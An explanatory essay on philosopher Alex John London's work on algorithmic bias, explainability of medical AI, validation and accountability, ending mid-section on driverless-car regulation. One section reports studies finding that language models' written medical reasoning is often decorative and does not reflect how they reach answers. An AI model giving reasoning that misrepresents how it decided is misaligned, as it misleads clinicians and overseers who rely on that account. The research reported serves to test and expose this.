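# Alex John London on black-box medical AI, accountability and AI ethics

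## Who is Alex John London, and when is an algorithm biased?

Alex John London is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the ethics of medicine, research with human subjects and artificial intelligence. He is the university's K&L Gates Professor of Ethics and Computational Technologies and formerly held its Clara L. West chair in ethics and philosophy, according to the PhilPeople directory entry *Alex John London*.

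He came to AI from research ethics, the study of what researchers may do to their subjects and what they owe them. His faculty page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Alex John London*, lists him as a member of the working group that revised the CIOMS guidelines, an international code for biomedical research (2012 to 2016), and of the ethics group of the HIV Prevention Trials Network for eleven years. In his book *For the Common Good* (2021), London complains that research ethics focuses on harm to participants and largely neglects the harm that ineffective or inequitable medicine does to everyone else. He defends a duty to promote research that gives health systems the knowledge they need to protect people's basic interests. He also holds that such research must be voluntary cooperation that respects its contributors as free and equal.

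London sat on the World Health Organization's expert group on the ethics and governance of AI for health from 2019 to 2025. The group published a general report in 2021 and guidance on large multi-modal models (systems that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images) in 2024. Both are collective documents, not statements of London's personal views.

### How a model learns, and some terms

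In machine learning, developers use records of past cases to produce the rule a system will follow, rather than writing it themselves. To predict which patients will return to hospital within a month of discharge, for example, they gather the files of former patients, note who came back, and run a learning algorithm on the data. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. Fazelpour and Danks (2021) explain in *Algorithmic bias* that developers usually fit the model on one part of the data, the training set, and check it on a separate part, the test set. In debates about bias, the word "algorithm" nearly always means the finished model, which reflects the patterns in the records, including those left by past mistakes and unfairness.

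A model is called a black box when people can observe what goes in and what comes out, but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other because it contains so many interacting numbers.

London emphasizes validation most, which means testing a system's performance empirically on the task and in the setting where people will use it. A good score on a test set can fall well short of validation, since the test set often comes from the same hospital as the training set. Validation requires a defined intended use, which is the specific task, population and setting the system is meant for. The closest comparison is a drug's indication, the specific condition a regulator approves it to treat.

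Carnegie Mellon University lists accountability and non-domination, two terms from ethics and political philosophy, among the aims of London's work on AI. Accountability means that identifiable people or institutions must justify a system's use and answer for avoidable errors. Non-domination means not being subject to another's arbitrary power. Even a well-meaning hospital dominates its patients if it can decide their care as it pleases and they cannot contest its decisions.

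### Bias as deviation from a standard

London's best-known early contribution to AI ethics is *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, a short conference paper with David Danks, then his colleague at Carnegie Mellon. The two also wrote about regulating autonomous vehicles. Danks and London (2017) begin by observing that public debate used "algorithmic bias" for many faults with different causes, and then looked for a single solution. Their example is the software that courts use to predict whether an offender will reoffend. Critics had called it racially biased. Danks and London agree that the worry is real, but they find several possible biases in the case (statistical, ethical and legal), each entering at a different point.

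They propose using "bias" in an older, more neutral sense, in which it "simply refers to deviation from a standard". An estimate is statistically biased if it departs from a statistical standard, such as the true value in the population. A judgment is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm, and legally biased if it departs from the law. The same output can be biased under one standard but not another.

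In the US labour statistics that Danks and London cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ sharply from women's share of the population, so both professions show a statistical bias. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and on how the gap came about. The 7.8% figure is a good reason to look for unfair barriers, but it isn't enough to establish whether they exist. Danks and London allow that the two figures may differ as evidence. Women have historically faced workplace discrimination and men have not, so a gap that disadvantages women is more likely to reflect discrimination.

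### Five sources of bias in one hospital

Danks and London distinguish five sources of bias. To illustrate the fourth, they describe a healthcare system that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic with different characteristics and fewer resources. This section extends their example to all five sources by adding further details. Suppose the research hospital builds a model to rank discharged patients for a limited number of places in a follow-up programme, and the clinic later adopts it.

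The first source is training data. The model learns from the research hospital's patients, who may be sicker than most and live closer to specialists. Whether this counts as a bias depends on the intended use. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car that learns only from the streets of Pittsburgh. The car may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it does relative to driving across the whole United States, where its makers intend to sell it.

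The second source of bias, algorithmic focus, concerns which available information the model uses. Suppose a patient's ethnicity helps predict readmission but the law forbids using it to allocate care. The developers then have to choose which bias to accept, because a model that uses ethnicity deviates from the legal standard, while one that leaves it out loses relevant information and so deviates from the statistical standard.

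Algorithmic processing bias is bias in the method of calculation itself, and developers often introduce it on purpose. The hospital may have seen only a dozen patients with some rare condition, and a model that relied only on their outcomes would produce estimates that varied widely by chance. So the developers pull its estimates for small groups towards the average. This can help because the expected squared error of an estimate equals the square of its bias plus its variance. An estimate with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an expected squared error of 5, so it is better than an unbiased estimate with a variance of 9, whose expected squared error is 9.

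Danks and London use the clinic as their example of transfer context bias. Its patients differ from the research hospital's, so the system's predictions will almost certainly be statistically off. If the system was also designed on the assumption that the clinic has the hospital's resources, it may allocate care in a way that is morally wrong. Danks and London accept that this could be called the user's mistake, but they think many supposed cases of algorithmic bias are really cases of a system being used outside its intended use. This source of bias is hard to separate from the first, because if the developers had always meant the model for rural clinics, the fault would lie in the training data.

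The last source of bias is interpretation, a mismatch between the information a model produces and the information its user needs. It can arise even when the model is used as intended. The follow-up model might estimate the chance that a patient returns to hospital, while the clinic's staff read the score as how much the patient would gain from follow-up. A patient can be high on one and low on the other. Danks and London give a statistical version of the same error. A standard regression gives a non-zero weight to anything statistically associated with the outcome, given the other inputs, including the outcome's effects as well as its causes. People often read these weights as causal strengths, which is a mistake. It is easy to make in medicine, where a model can link asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia because asthmatic patients receive more intensive care.

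### Deliberate bias, and remedies outside the code

If bias is only deviation, some biases are desirable. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that will allocate healthcare and so affect the future population's health. Trained on accurate data, it would tend to preserve the present distribution of care, including its injustices. Its developers might therefore train it on data that reflect the distribution they think is right, deliberately deviating from the statistical facts to meet a moral standard. Developers can also use one bias to offset another. If they know that their sampling under-counts some group and cannot fix it, they can build an opposite bias into the processing.

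Neither correction helps when the code cannot be changed or when the problem comes from how people use the algorithm. The remedy may then lie with the user. The clinic could restrict the model to the kinds of patients it suits, or have a nurse review each case instead of acting on the score alone. Danks and London describe this second response as a compensating bias on the user's side. Users need to know what they are compensating for, but Danks and London observe that developers often do not disclose their training data, so someone using a system for its intended purpose may never learn that the data were biased. Without that disclosure, the advice is of little use to a small clinic.

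Danks and London leave one hard case unsettled. Most people think that gender is morally irrelevant to an evaluation of job performance. But gender might correlate with some trait T that carries information about performance, that nobody objects to using, and that is very hard to measure. An algorithm that used gender in place of T would still be using a category that ought to have no influence. Yet gender would serve only as a proxy for something legitimate, which makes the moral standard that forbids it less clear. Danks and London say they have no definite answer. Their framework helps explain why, since it can classify a deviation from a standard, but the question here is what the standard is. One might add that a proxy works on averages, so a woman whose level of T is unusual for women would receive a score that fits other women better than it fits her.

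Deleting gender from the data would not remove the problem. Fazelpour and Danks point out that other variables usually encode the deleted one, as American zip codes encode race.

### The objection to a neutral definition

People who call a system biased are normally accusing it, or its makers, of something. A definition that covers both a sensible statistical correction and a racist hiring tool seems to rob the accusation of its force, and a company under criticism could reply that every algorithm is biased in some sense. Friedman and Nissenbaum had used a narrower definition in 1996, setting aside the neutral, technical uses of the word and treating "bias of moral import" as a synonym for unfair discrimination, as Stinson (2025) recounts in *Fuck the Algorithm*.

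Stinson gives an example that fits the moral definition. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. This could have happened without anyone intending it. Stinson treats where a bias is located in a system and who is responsible for it as separate questions, and thinks it is hard to say whether the boards should have foreseen the harm.

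Danks and London answer that calling an algorithm biased is not, on its own, a very strong accusation, because it doesn't specify which norm the algorithm violates, by how much, from what source, or whether the violation is objectionable all things considered. Anyone who makes the charge has to name the norm. The charge in the Toronto case remains strong by this test, because the boards distributed schooling, a public good, by a rule that tracked ethnicity, and so departed from the norm that children should have equal access to it. The company that defends itself by saying all algorithms are biased has a weaker case, because its reply doesn't address the norm it is accused of violating.

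This seems right, but naming a standard does not make people agree on it. Whether a self-driving car that protects its passengers first is biased depends on whether all lives count equally or passengers may have special weight. Danks and London use this example and leave the moral question open. It also matters who has to specify the standard, because the people a system harms rarely have the data to measure a deviation from it. The 2017 paper does not discuss how they would get that data.

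Another objection is that the definition covers too much. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, note that every crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, but people don't call a burglary a bias. They prefer a definition from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, on which bias is the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context, such as equal treatment of two groups or equal odds for the two sides of a coin. Fazelpour and Danks had already narrowed the 2017 wording a little, to *systematic* deviation, which excludes a single burglary but perhaps not repeated burglaries by the same person. The symmetry account looks like a better definition of the word, but it changes less in practice than one might expect, because Waters and Honenberger also ask anyone who alleges bias to specify which standard the system violates and whether the violation is undesirable.

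Danks and London never claimed that their list of five sources was complete, and others have added to it. Silva and Kenney (2018) modified and extended it to locate ethnic bias. Fazelpour and Danks add the choice of problem as a source of bias. A university that wants to predict "student success" must first decide what success is. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, measuring success by first-year grades will count against them in a way that second-year grades would not. This bias exists before anyone has collected data. Fazelpour and Danks also reject the idea that algorithms are value-free, because developers nearly always optimise them for some measure of success, which somebody has to choose. So someone can accept the neutral definition of bias without believing that algorithms are neutral.

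### Fairness and social determinants

In August 2025 London and his co-authors posted *Algorithmic Fairness amid Social Determinants*, which they have since revised and retitled *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025). The paper bears on the 2017 taxonomy but does not cite it. Most technical work on fairness compares groups that differ in a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. London and his co-authors instead examine social determinants, features of people's surroundings that shape their lives without belonging to any one person. They aim to measure structural injustice, which social arrangements can produce without a prejudiced decision-maker.

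The first version works this out in a model of college admissions. Applicants come from a rich or a poor region, and some belong to an under-represented minority. By assumption, region affects academic preparedness but race, within a region, does not. Preparedness in each region follows a Gamma distribution, a flexible skewed curve with one parameter for its shape and one for its scale. A selective college has fewer places than applicants, and the first version compares three ways of filling them.

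Under a quota, the college reserves a share of its places for minority applicants equal to η times their share p of the applicant pool. The theorem gives a condition under which the college will then demand more of a non-minority applicant from the poor region than of a minority applicant from the rich one. The condition is that, at every cut-off, applicants from the rich region succeed less than η(1 − p)/(1 − ηp) times as often as applicants from the poor region. As an invented example, suppose minority applicants are a fifth of the pool and the quota gives them 30% of the places. Then p is 0.2, η is 1.5 and the expression is about 1.7. If the ratio of success rates stays below that, the theorem guarantees the unfair result. With a wider gap between regions the result may still occur, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, which is a real limitation because wide gaps matter most.

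The second method, "plus factors", treats minority applicants' scores as somewhat better than they are. If places are scarce enough and the two regional curves have the same shape, this helps minority applicants from the rich region more than those from the poor region. Proportionally more applicants from the rich region score close to the cut-off, so the adjustment lifts more of them over it. The third method, a top-percentage plan, admits the best applicants from each region using a separate cut-off for each. It shifts places from the rich region to the poor one without regard to race.

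The first two results show a risk in using compensating biases, which Danks and London said in 2017 could be justified. A quota is such a bias, a deliberate statistical deviation that serves a moral standard. In the model, a quota can satisfy a standard framed in terms of race while violating another framed in terms of where people grew up. An audit by race alone would not detect that violation.

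The evidence from actual admissions is thin. The authors fitted their model to summary statistics for applicants to the University of California in 2023 and had no individual records. The three "regions" in the results are products of the fitting, not geographic areas, and the authors acknowledge that the summary data leave the solution under-constrained. In the fitted model, race and region are associated and admission is unequal across groups, although California has barred the university from considering race since 1996. The fit cannot test whether race affects preparedness within a region, because the model assumes it does not. The revised version adds a study of US census data and an application to breast cancer screening in an American health system, and concludes more firmly that developers should audit for structural injustice before they try to correct anything.

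## Must a medical AI system be able to explain its decisions?

In 2019 London argued in a short essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, against the idea that medical AI must be explainable. Explainability here means being able to give reasons for a particular decision, ideally in terms of causes, such as what is going wrong in the patient's body. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time. Two authors kept coming up as figureheads, London for putting accuracy first and the philosopher Luciano Floridi for making explainability a fifth principle of biomedical ethics, alongside autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice.

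### Experts who can give reasons

The view London opposes is old. Aristotle used *techne* for a productive craft whose practitioners know why their methods work. In his example, one person knows from experience that chicken is healthy, and another knows only the theory that lean meat is healthy. A physician with the techne knows both, and can recommend chicken because it is lean. In the 1980s William Swartout, who worked on expert systems (programs that give specialist advice), held computers to a similar standard. A doctor who consults a human expert can ask whether the expert considered some finding and how much it mattered. Swartout thought a program that gives medical advice should be able to answer the same questions from sound medical principles.

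Structural engineers meet this standard because they can calculate how a bridge will behave under load and tell the people paying for it which features are negotiable. London grants that such explanations, besides reassuring people, let them judge a decision on its merits and hold the expert accountable for avoidable errors. They also help to show that the expert isn't imposing arbitrary preferences.

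Designers don't give a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) a theory of disease. The model fits whatever regularities it finds in patient records. London mentions a model that associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission to hospital. Knowing that the model uses the test doesn't tell a doctor what causes readmission or how to prevent it.

### The argument in steps

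London replies that medicine is often not like bridge-building. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts can justify their decisions by causal explanation only where they know the relevant causes fairly completely.
2. Medicine often lacks this knowledge. Some treatments work although nobody can explain them, and some plausible theories are false.
3. Where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing is better evidence that something works than a theory about why it should.
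4. People can test how accurate a model is without being able to explain its outputs.
5. Choosing a less accurate model over a more accurate one puts patients at risk, through missed diagnoses and unnecessary further tests.
6. Anyone who accepts that risk needs concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will offset it.
7. Explainability and interpretability do not bring such benefits as a matter of course.
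8. So a general requirement that medical AI be explainable or interpretable is unfounded, and may harm patients.

Most of London's examples support the second premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabilizer for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. By contrast, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate (a form of vitamin A) to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

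London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the relevant trials, the doctor adjusts the treatment based on experience, using associations that nobody else can inspect and another doctor might not share.

London concludes that, without concrete assurance of offsetting benefits to patients, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". He is rejecting a general rule, so one could still choose a simple model in a particular case for a good reason. His conclusion also doesn't count against simpler models that are just as accurate, because the fifth premise doesn't apply to them. He limits it to fields where causal knowledge is lacking.

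Blackman and Veerapen collect several objections to the comparison with drugs. One is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which factors went into the decision, and can hold back if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare the patient with the people in a model's training data. That works only if developers disclose the data, and Danks and London themselves observed in 2017 that developers often do not.

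Another objection is that a drug's effect usually carries over from the trial to the clinic, whereas a model's accuracy may not carry over to another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many images ungradable. This difference is real, but it seems to be a reason to test models in more places. An explanation of how the model graded good photographs would not have warned anyone about the lighting.

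### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case in this debate comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

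Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and that care was effective enough to lower their death rate. But a hospital that used a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to send home might have sent home the patients who most needed hospital care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to repair this fault, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which gives each of the patient's characteristics a weight and adds them up. It had learned the asthma pattern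 too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

London describes Caruana and colleagues as preferring less accurate but more transparent models. That description fits the choice made in the 1990s. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On one of the project's datasets, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On the other, which the 2015 paper reuses, the gap was only about 0.02.

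It does not fit the model that Caruana and colleagues introduced in 2015. This model, a GA2M, gives each feature *x* its own curve *f* and adds the curves together, along with a few terms for pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can see from each curve how much that feature adds to the risk. A patient with a total score of −2.2 has about a 10% chance of dying, which is close to the average in the data. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one extra point raises this patient's total to −1.2 and the chance of dying to about 23%.

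Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on 4,352 pneumonia patients whose records they had kept out of training, and on a much larger set of hospital readmissions:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM (single-feature curves only) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
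| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M was more accurate than the opaque methods, random forests and LogitBoost, on pneumonia and 0.0002 behind on readmission. The comparison leaves out the old neural networks, but if they scored about 0.02 above logistic regression, they would be near 0.86, roughly level with the GA2M. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says outright that the new model is as accurate as the best of them.

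London's main point, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that the asthma result looks like a bias only if the model is meant to estimate patients' risk before they receive any care. The data could not support that estimate, because every patient's outcome reflected the treatment they had received. The model instead estimated the risk of dying *given standard practice*, and it was right about that risk for asthmatics. A hospital could use such a model to find groups of patients who are dying despite standard care and might need more. London adds that with fuller records of who received which treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. So he thinks developers should work out which judgements their data can support, validate the model for those and restrict its use to them.

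Caruana partly agrees with this. In his 2017 account, an insurer setting money aside for future claims would want the model that predicts lower risk for asthmatics, while a hospital deciding whom to admit would not. Whether the model is correct depends on its use. He concludes that people must be able to see what a model has learned, because otherwise they can't judge whether it suits their purpose.

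I think Caruana has the better of this particular exchange, at least in part.

Testing the model's accuracy on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care. Correcting the asthma term would probably have lowered the model's score. A trial of the model in real admissions could have exposed the problem, but only by endangering asthmatic patients, and the 1990s team rejected the networks because it was planning a trial. London can answer that anyone who asked how the data arose would have seen the general problem without inspecting the model. But that question would not have identified which patients were affected. The GA2M's curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not noticed.

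### What "interpretable" can mean

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) showed that researchers used the word in several senses, two of which London uses in his argument.

One kind of interpretability is explanation after the fact. A program might write a sentence to accompany its diagnosis, highlight the part of a scan that most influenced it, or show similar past cases. People are interpretable in this sense, since they can nearly always give a reason for what they did. But many such reasons can fit the same decision, and the one a person gives may not be the real one. Lipton's example is college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination. London argues that if interpretability requires only this kind of explanation, opaque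 models can provide it too, so it gives no reason to prefer a less accurate model. It is also unlikely to help anyone keep a system reliable.

The other sense is that a person could take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Deep learning models fail this test, as do linear models with thousands of inputs and most human decisions. Even when a person can do this, the calculations only combine associations. London doubts that following them would improve reliability enough to make up for lost accuracy, and he worries that it would encourage people to treat the associations as causes. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that it is "tempting" to read their own model's curves causally, although some would change if they added or removed other features.

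Lipton distinguishes a further sense that London does not discuss, in which each part of a model has an intelligible meaning of its own. This sense fits the GA2M best. Its readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once, but a doctor can examine the asthma term separately. That was enough to find the fault, so London's case against the two senses he considers doesn't settle the matter.

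### Reasoning written by language models

Large language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the question about rationalization more pressing than it was in 2019. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text reflects what produces the answers. They gave 14 models questions from four medical benchmarks, then changed a clinically meaningful detail, such as reversing a negation or swapping the patient's sex. In one case, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", but the model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

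Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change 72.9% of the time. Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so the unchanged answers alone don't show a failure. A good doctor might also pass over an irrelevant change in the patient's age without comment. But accuracy also stayed about the same when the researchers corrupted the written reasoning or asked the models to answer without writing any, and those results are harder to dismiss.

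Most of these models were small, and none was among the strongest of 2026. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6-R. Across 486 medical questions, removing any single step of its reasoning changed the answer less than 2% of the time. Redundancy may explain some of this, since an argument can often hold without one of its steps.

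These findings support London's point that a plausible rationale is weak evidence of how a decision was made. A hospital that accepted a language model because it "shows its reasoning" would be relying on text that may have little connection to how the model reached its answer. The findings do not count against models like the GA2M, which calculates its predictions directly from the curves it shows.

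### Whether opaque models are more accurate

London's argument matters in practice because accuracy is assumed to come at the expense of interpretability. Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, calls this assumption a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. Her examples include a three-rule model that used only age and number of past crimes to predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that needs more than 130 inputs. She also argues that being able to read a model helps people find errors in the data, which can make the next version more accurate.

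Rudin is as critical of after-the-fact explanations as London is. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. London recommends validating the black box and doing without the explanation, while Rudin recommends building a model that doesn't need a separate explanation.

Blackman and Veerapen reply to Rudin that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, and the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole set. So requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable performance, and may reduce it. This is true, but it is little help in making an actual choice, because there may be no reduction, and developers with limited data don't find the best possible model anyway. A restriction can then improve the model they do find, just as pulling estimates for small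 groups towards the average can reduce their error.

The pneumonia figures support Rudin's view, but they come from tables of patient characteristics. She accepts that deep learning has made image analysis much more accurate, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing that accuracy. London's conclusion applies only where interpretability reduces accuracy, so her objection doesn't refute it. But her objection does mean that such cases may be less common than he suggests, and that developers should try an interpretable model before claiming it would be less accurate.

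### Whether doctors need to understand the output

The fullest reply to London is *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), by the Monash University philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard. They argue that he too readily infers benefits to patients' health from a model's accuracy. A diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it well, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when it has a good record, especially if they find it opaque. Some doctors may also want something other than maximum accuracy. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge for themselves. The three philosophers conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy could itself be a lethal prejudice.

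Hatherley and colleagues are right about the gap between accuracy and benefit, which London overlooks in his fifth premise. But his sixth premise is compatible with their point. If patients do better when their doctors use a less accurate model that they understand, that is the kind of offsetting benefit he asks for, and he also wants trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. They still disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Hatherley and colleagues show that an interpretable model *could* do better in use, but they don't point to a case where one has.

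It is also unclear whether explanations help doctors catch errors. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones and could be misled by the latter. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) adds that people find it hard not to read explanations causally. They may then trust a model because its explanation fits what they already believe, or dismiss a good model because its explanation doesn't. For now, designers may have to work around doctors' reluctance to use opaque tools, but Lipton had already warned against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy institutional biases against new methods.

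### Questioning a doctor, questioning a model

People can ask a doctor whether she noticed an allergy, tell her something she didn't know and perhaps change her mind. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparency matters because it lets medical practitioners engage critically with a model's recommendations. Without transparency, a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with the model's may have no rational way to decide between them. Some of the writers Blackman and Veerapen review fear that she will follow the model because that is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

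London's essay suggests one answer, which is that a doctor's stated reasons may be rationalizations. That is true but incomplete, because questioning a doctor can bring new facts into the decision even if she misreports her motives. A better answer is that people can question a model by changing an input and running it again. Removing a patient's allergy from the input, for example, is a more direct test of whether the allergy affected the decision than asking a doctor, though it doesn't show whether the allergy *should* have affected it.

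Blackman and Veerapen answer that a model's output is only one piece of evidence, which a doctor must still weigh against everything else she knows about the patient. They compare the output to clinical guidelines, in which about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. They reject the more common comparison with MRI scanners because the radiologists who read the scans understand the physics.

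This reply depends on a doctor making the decision, and Blackman and Veerapen accept that there is a compelling case against black boxes that decide on their own. The problem is sharpest when a model helps to ration care. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability in these cases. If a hospital refuses a patient a place in a follow-up programme, she has a complaint that a correctly diagnosed patient does not, and the model's average accuracy doesn't answer it. She needs to know the grounds for the refusal to contest it. The hospital could meet part of this demand by publishing its reasons for using the model and having a person reconsider each refusal. But if that person can't tell why the patient's score was low, they may be able to do little more than read the score again.

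## How should AI systems be tested, and who should answer for them?

London wants hospitals and regulators to rely on evidence that a system does a stated job well, instead of requiring it to be explainable. He outlined the necessary tests at the end of his 2019 essay and returned to them in several later papers.

### From permitted use to audit

Testing starts before anyone trains a model, when developers check that their data suit the planned use. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (London, 2022) describes hospitals that skipped this step and used predictions of how much newly admitted patients would cost to decide who should get extra services. The predictions may have been accurate, but Black patients were likely to be sicker than white patients with the same expected costs. As a result, Black patients got lower priority than equally sick white patients.

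Next, someone has to name the permitted use and discourage likely uses that nobody has tested, because a model that predicts well may be no guide to treatment. London's example is tobacco-stained fingers, which at age 50 may reliably predict lung cancer by 60, although cleaning them won't change the risk. A model that has learned this pattern estimates p(t | m), the probability of an outcome *t* among people in whom doctors observe a feature *m*. Someone choosing a treatment needs p(t | do(m)), the probability of *t* if they intervene to bring *m* about.

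London also asks developers to test the system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings. The sets have to be independent, which is hard to ensure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people expanded collections of medical images, renamed them and passed them on, so developers could unknowingly test a model on images they had used to train it. Many models have never been tested on outside data, including 58% of the cardiovascular prediction models in one registry that London cites.

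Developers should also look for the conditions under which a system performs badly. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which London co-wrote, mentions a model that detected respiratory conditions much better in patients with a chest tube. Because a chest tube is a treatment for such conditions, the model was best at detecting illness that doctors had already found, and an average score over all patients would hide this.

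Before hospitals adopt an AI system, researchers should compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, one that follows new patients and measures outcomes that matter to them. London cites a review of 65 randomized trials in which about two-fifths of the prediction tools had performed well in earlier studies but did not benefit patients more than routine care. Regulators have often accepted weaker evidence than a prospective trial. Of 130 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), all but four appear to have relied solely on studies of past data.

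The last step is to keep auditing the system after deployment, because patients and medical practice change. During the pandemic, for example, sepsis alerts increased in health systems that used AI to monitor patients.

### A trial in breast screening

A Swedish trial of AI in mammography shows what a prospective trial can settle. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The example isn't London's, since his essay came out seven years earlier.

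The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, with no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by the news service ecancer.

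The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

The detection figure is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers barely fall. If the groups were the same size, then for every 100 interval cancers in the control group there were 88 in the AI group, and screening found about 282 cancers in the control group and about 363 in the AI group. Screening with AI therefore found about 81 more cancers but prevented, at most, about 12 interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, so those women gained time. Others might never have caused harm, and those women may have had treatment they didn't need.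 London warned in 2022 that faster or more accurate diagnosis helps only if it doesn't create new waste by finding disease that is not clinically meaningful.

These results don't show whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, or whether another AI system or radiologists in another country would do as well. Still, they are much better evidence than most medical AI has, and collecting them didn't require anyone to explain how the system scores a mammogram. Because the results come from radiologists working with the AI, a hospital that dismissed its radiologists could not rely on them.

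### Accountability without explanation

London thinks restricting each system to the uses it has been validated for protects both accountability and non-domination, even if the model stays opaque.

The idea seems to be that a stated use and a published test support accountability by giving people something to check. If a developer misreports its results, or a hospital uses the system on patients outside the approved group, people can identify the wrong without reconstructing the model's calculations. As for non-domination, a hospital that adopts a tool because it beat the alternatives in a fair trial isn't choosing arbitrarily, since patients can examine its reason.

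This works better for deciding whether to adopt a system than for making a decision about one patient. It also gives power to whoever chooses the benchmark. One model might be better at preventing readmissions and another at keeping patients independent at home, so the choice of outcome could determine which one passes. It therefore matters who runs the tests and sets the thresholds, a question London answers in most detail when writing about cars.

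### Why driverless cars need more than standards

Danks and London published *Regulating Autonomous Systems: Beyond Standards* in 2017, and Rea (2017) summarized it for their university in *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue*. Regulators keep roads safe by testing vehicles' mechanical parts and licensing drivers. Danks and London pointed out that regulators had no comparable way to assess a car that drives itself.

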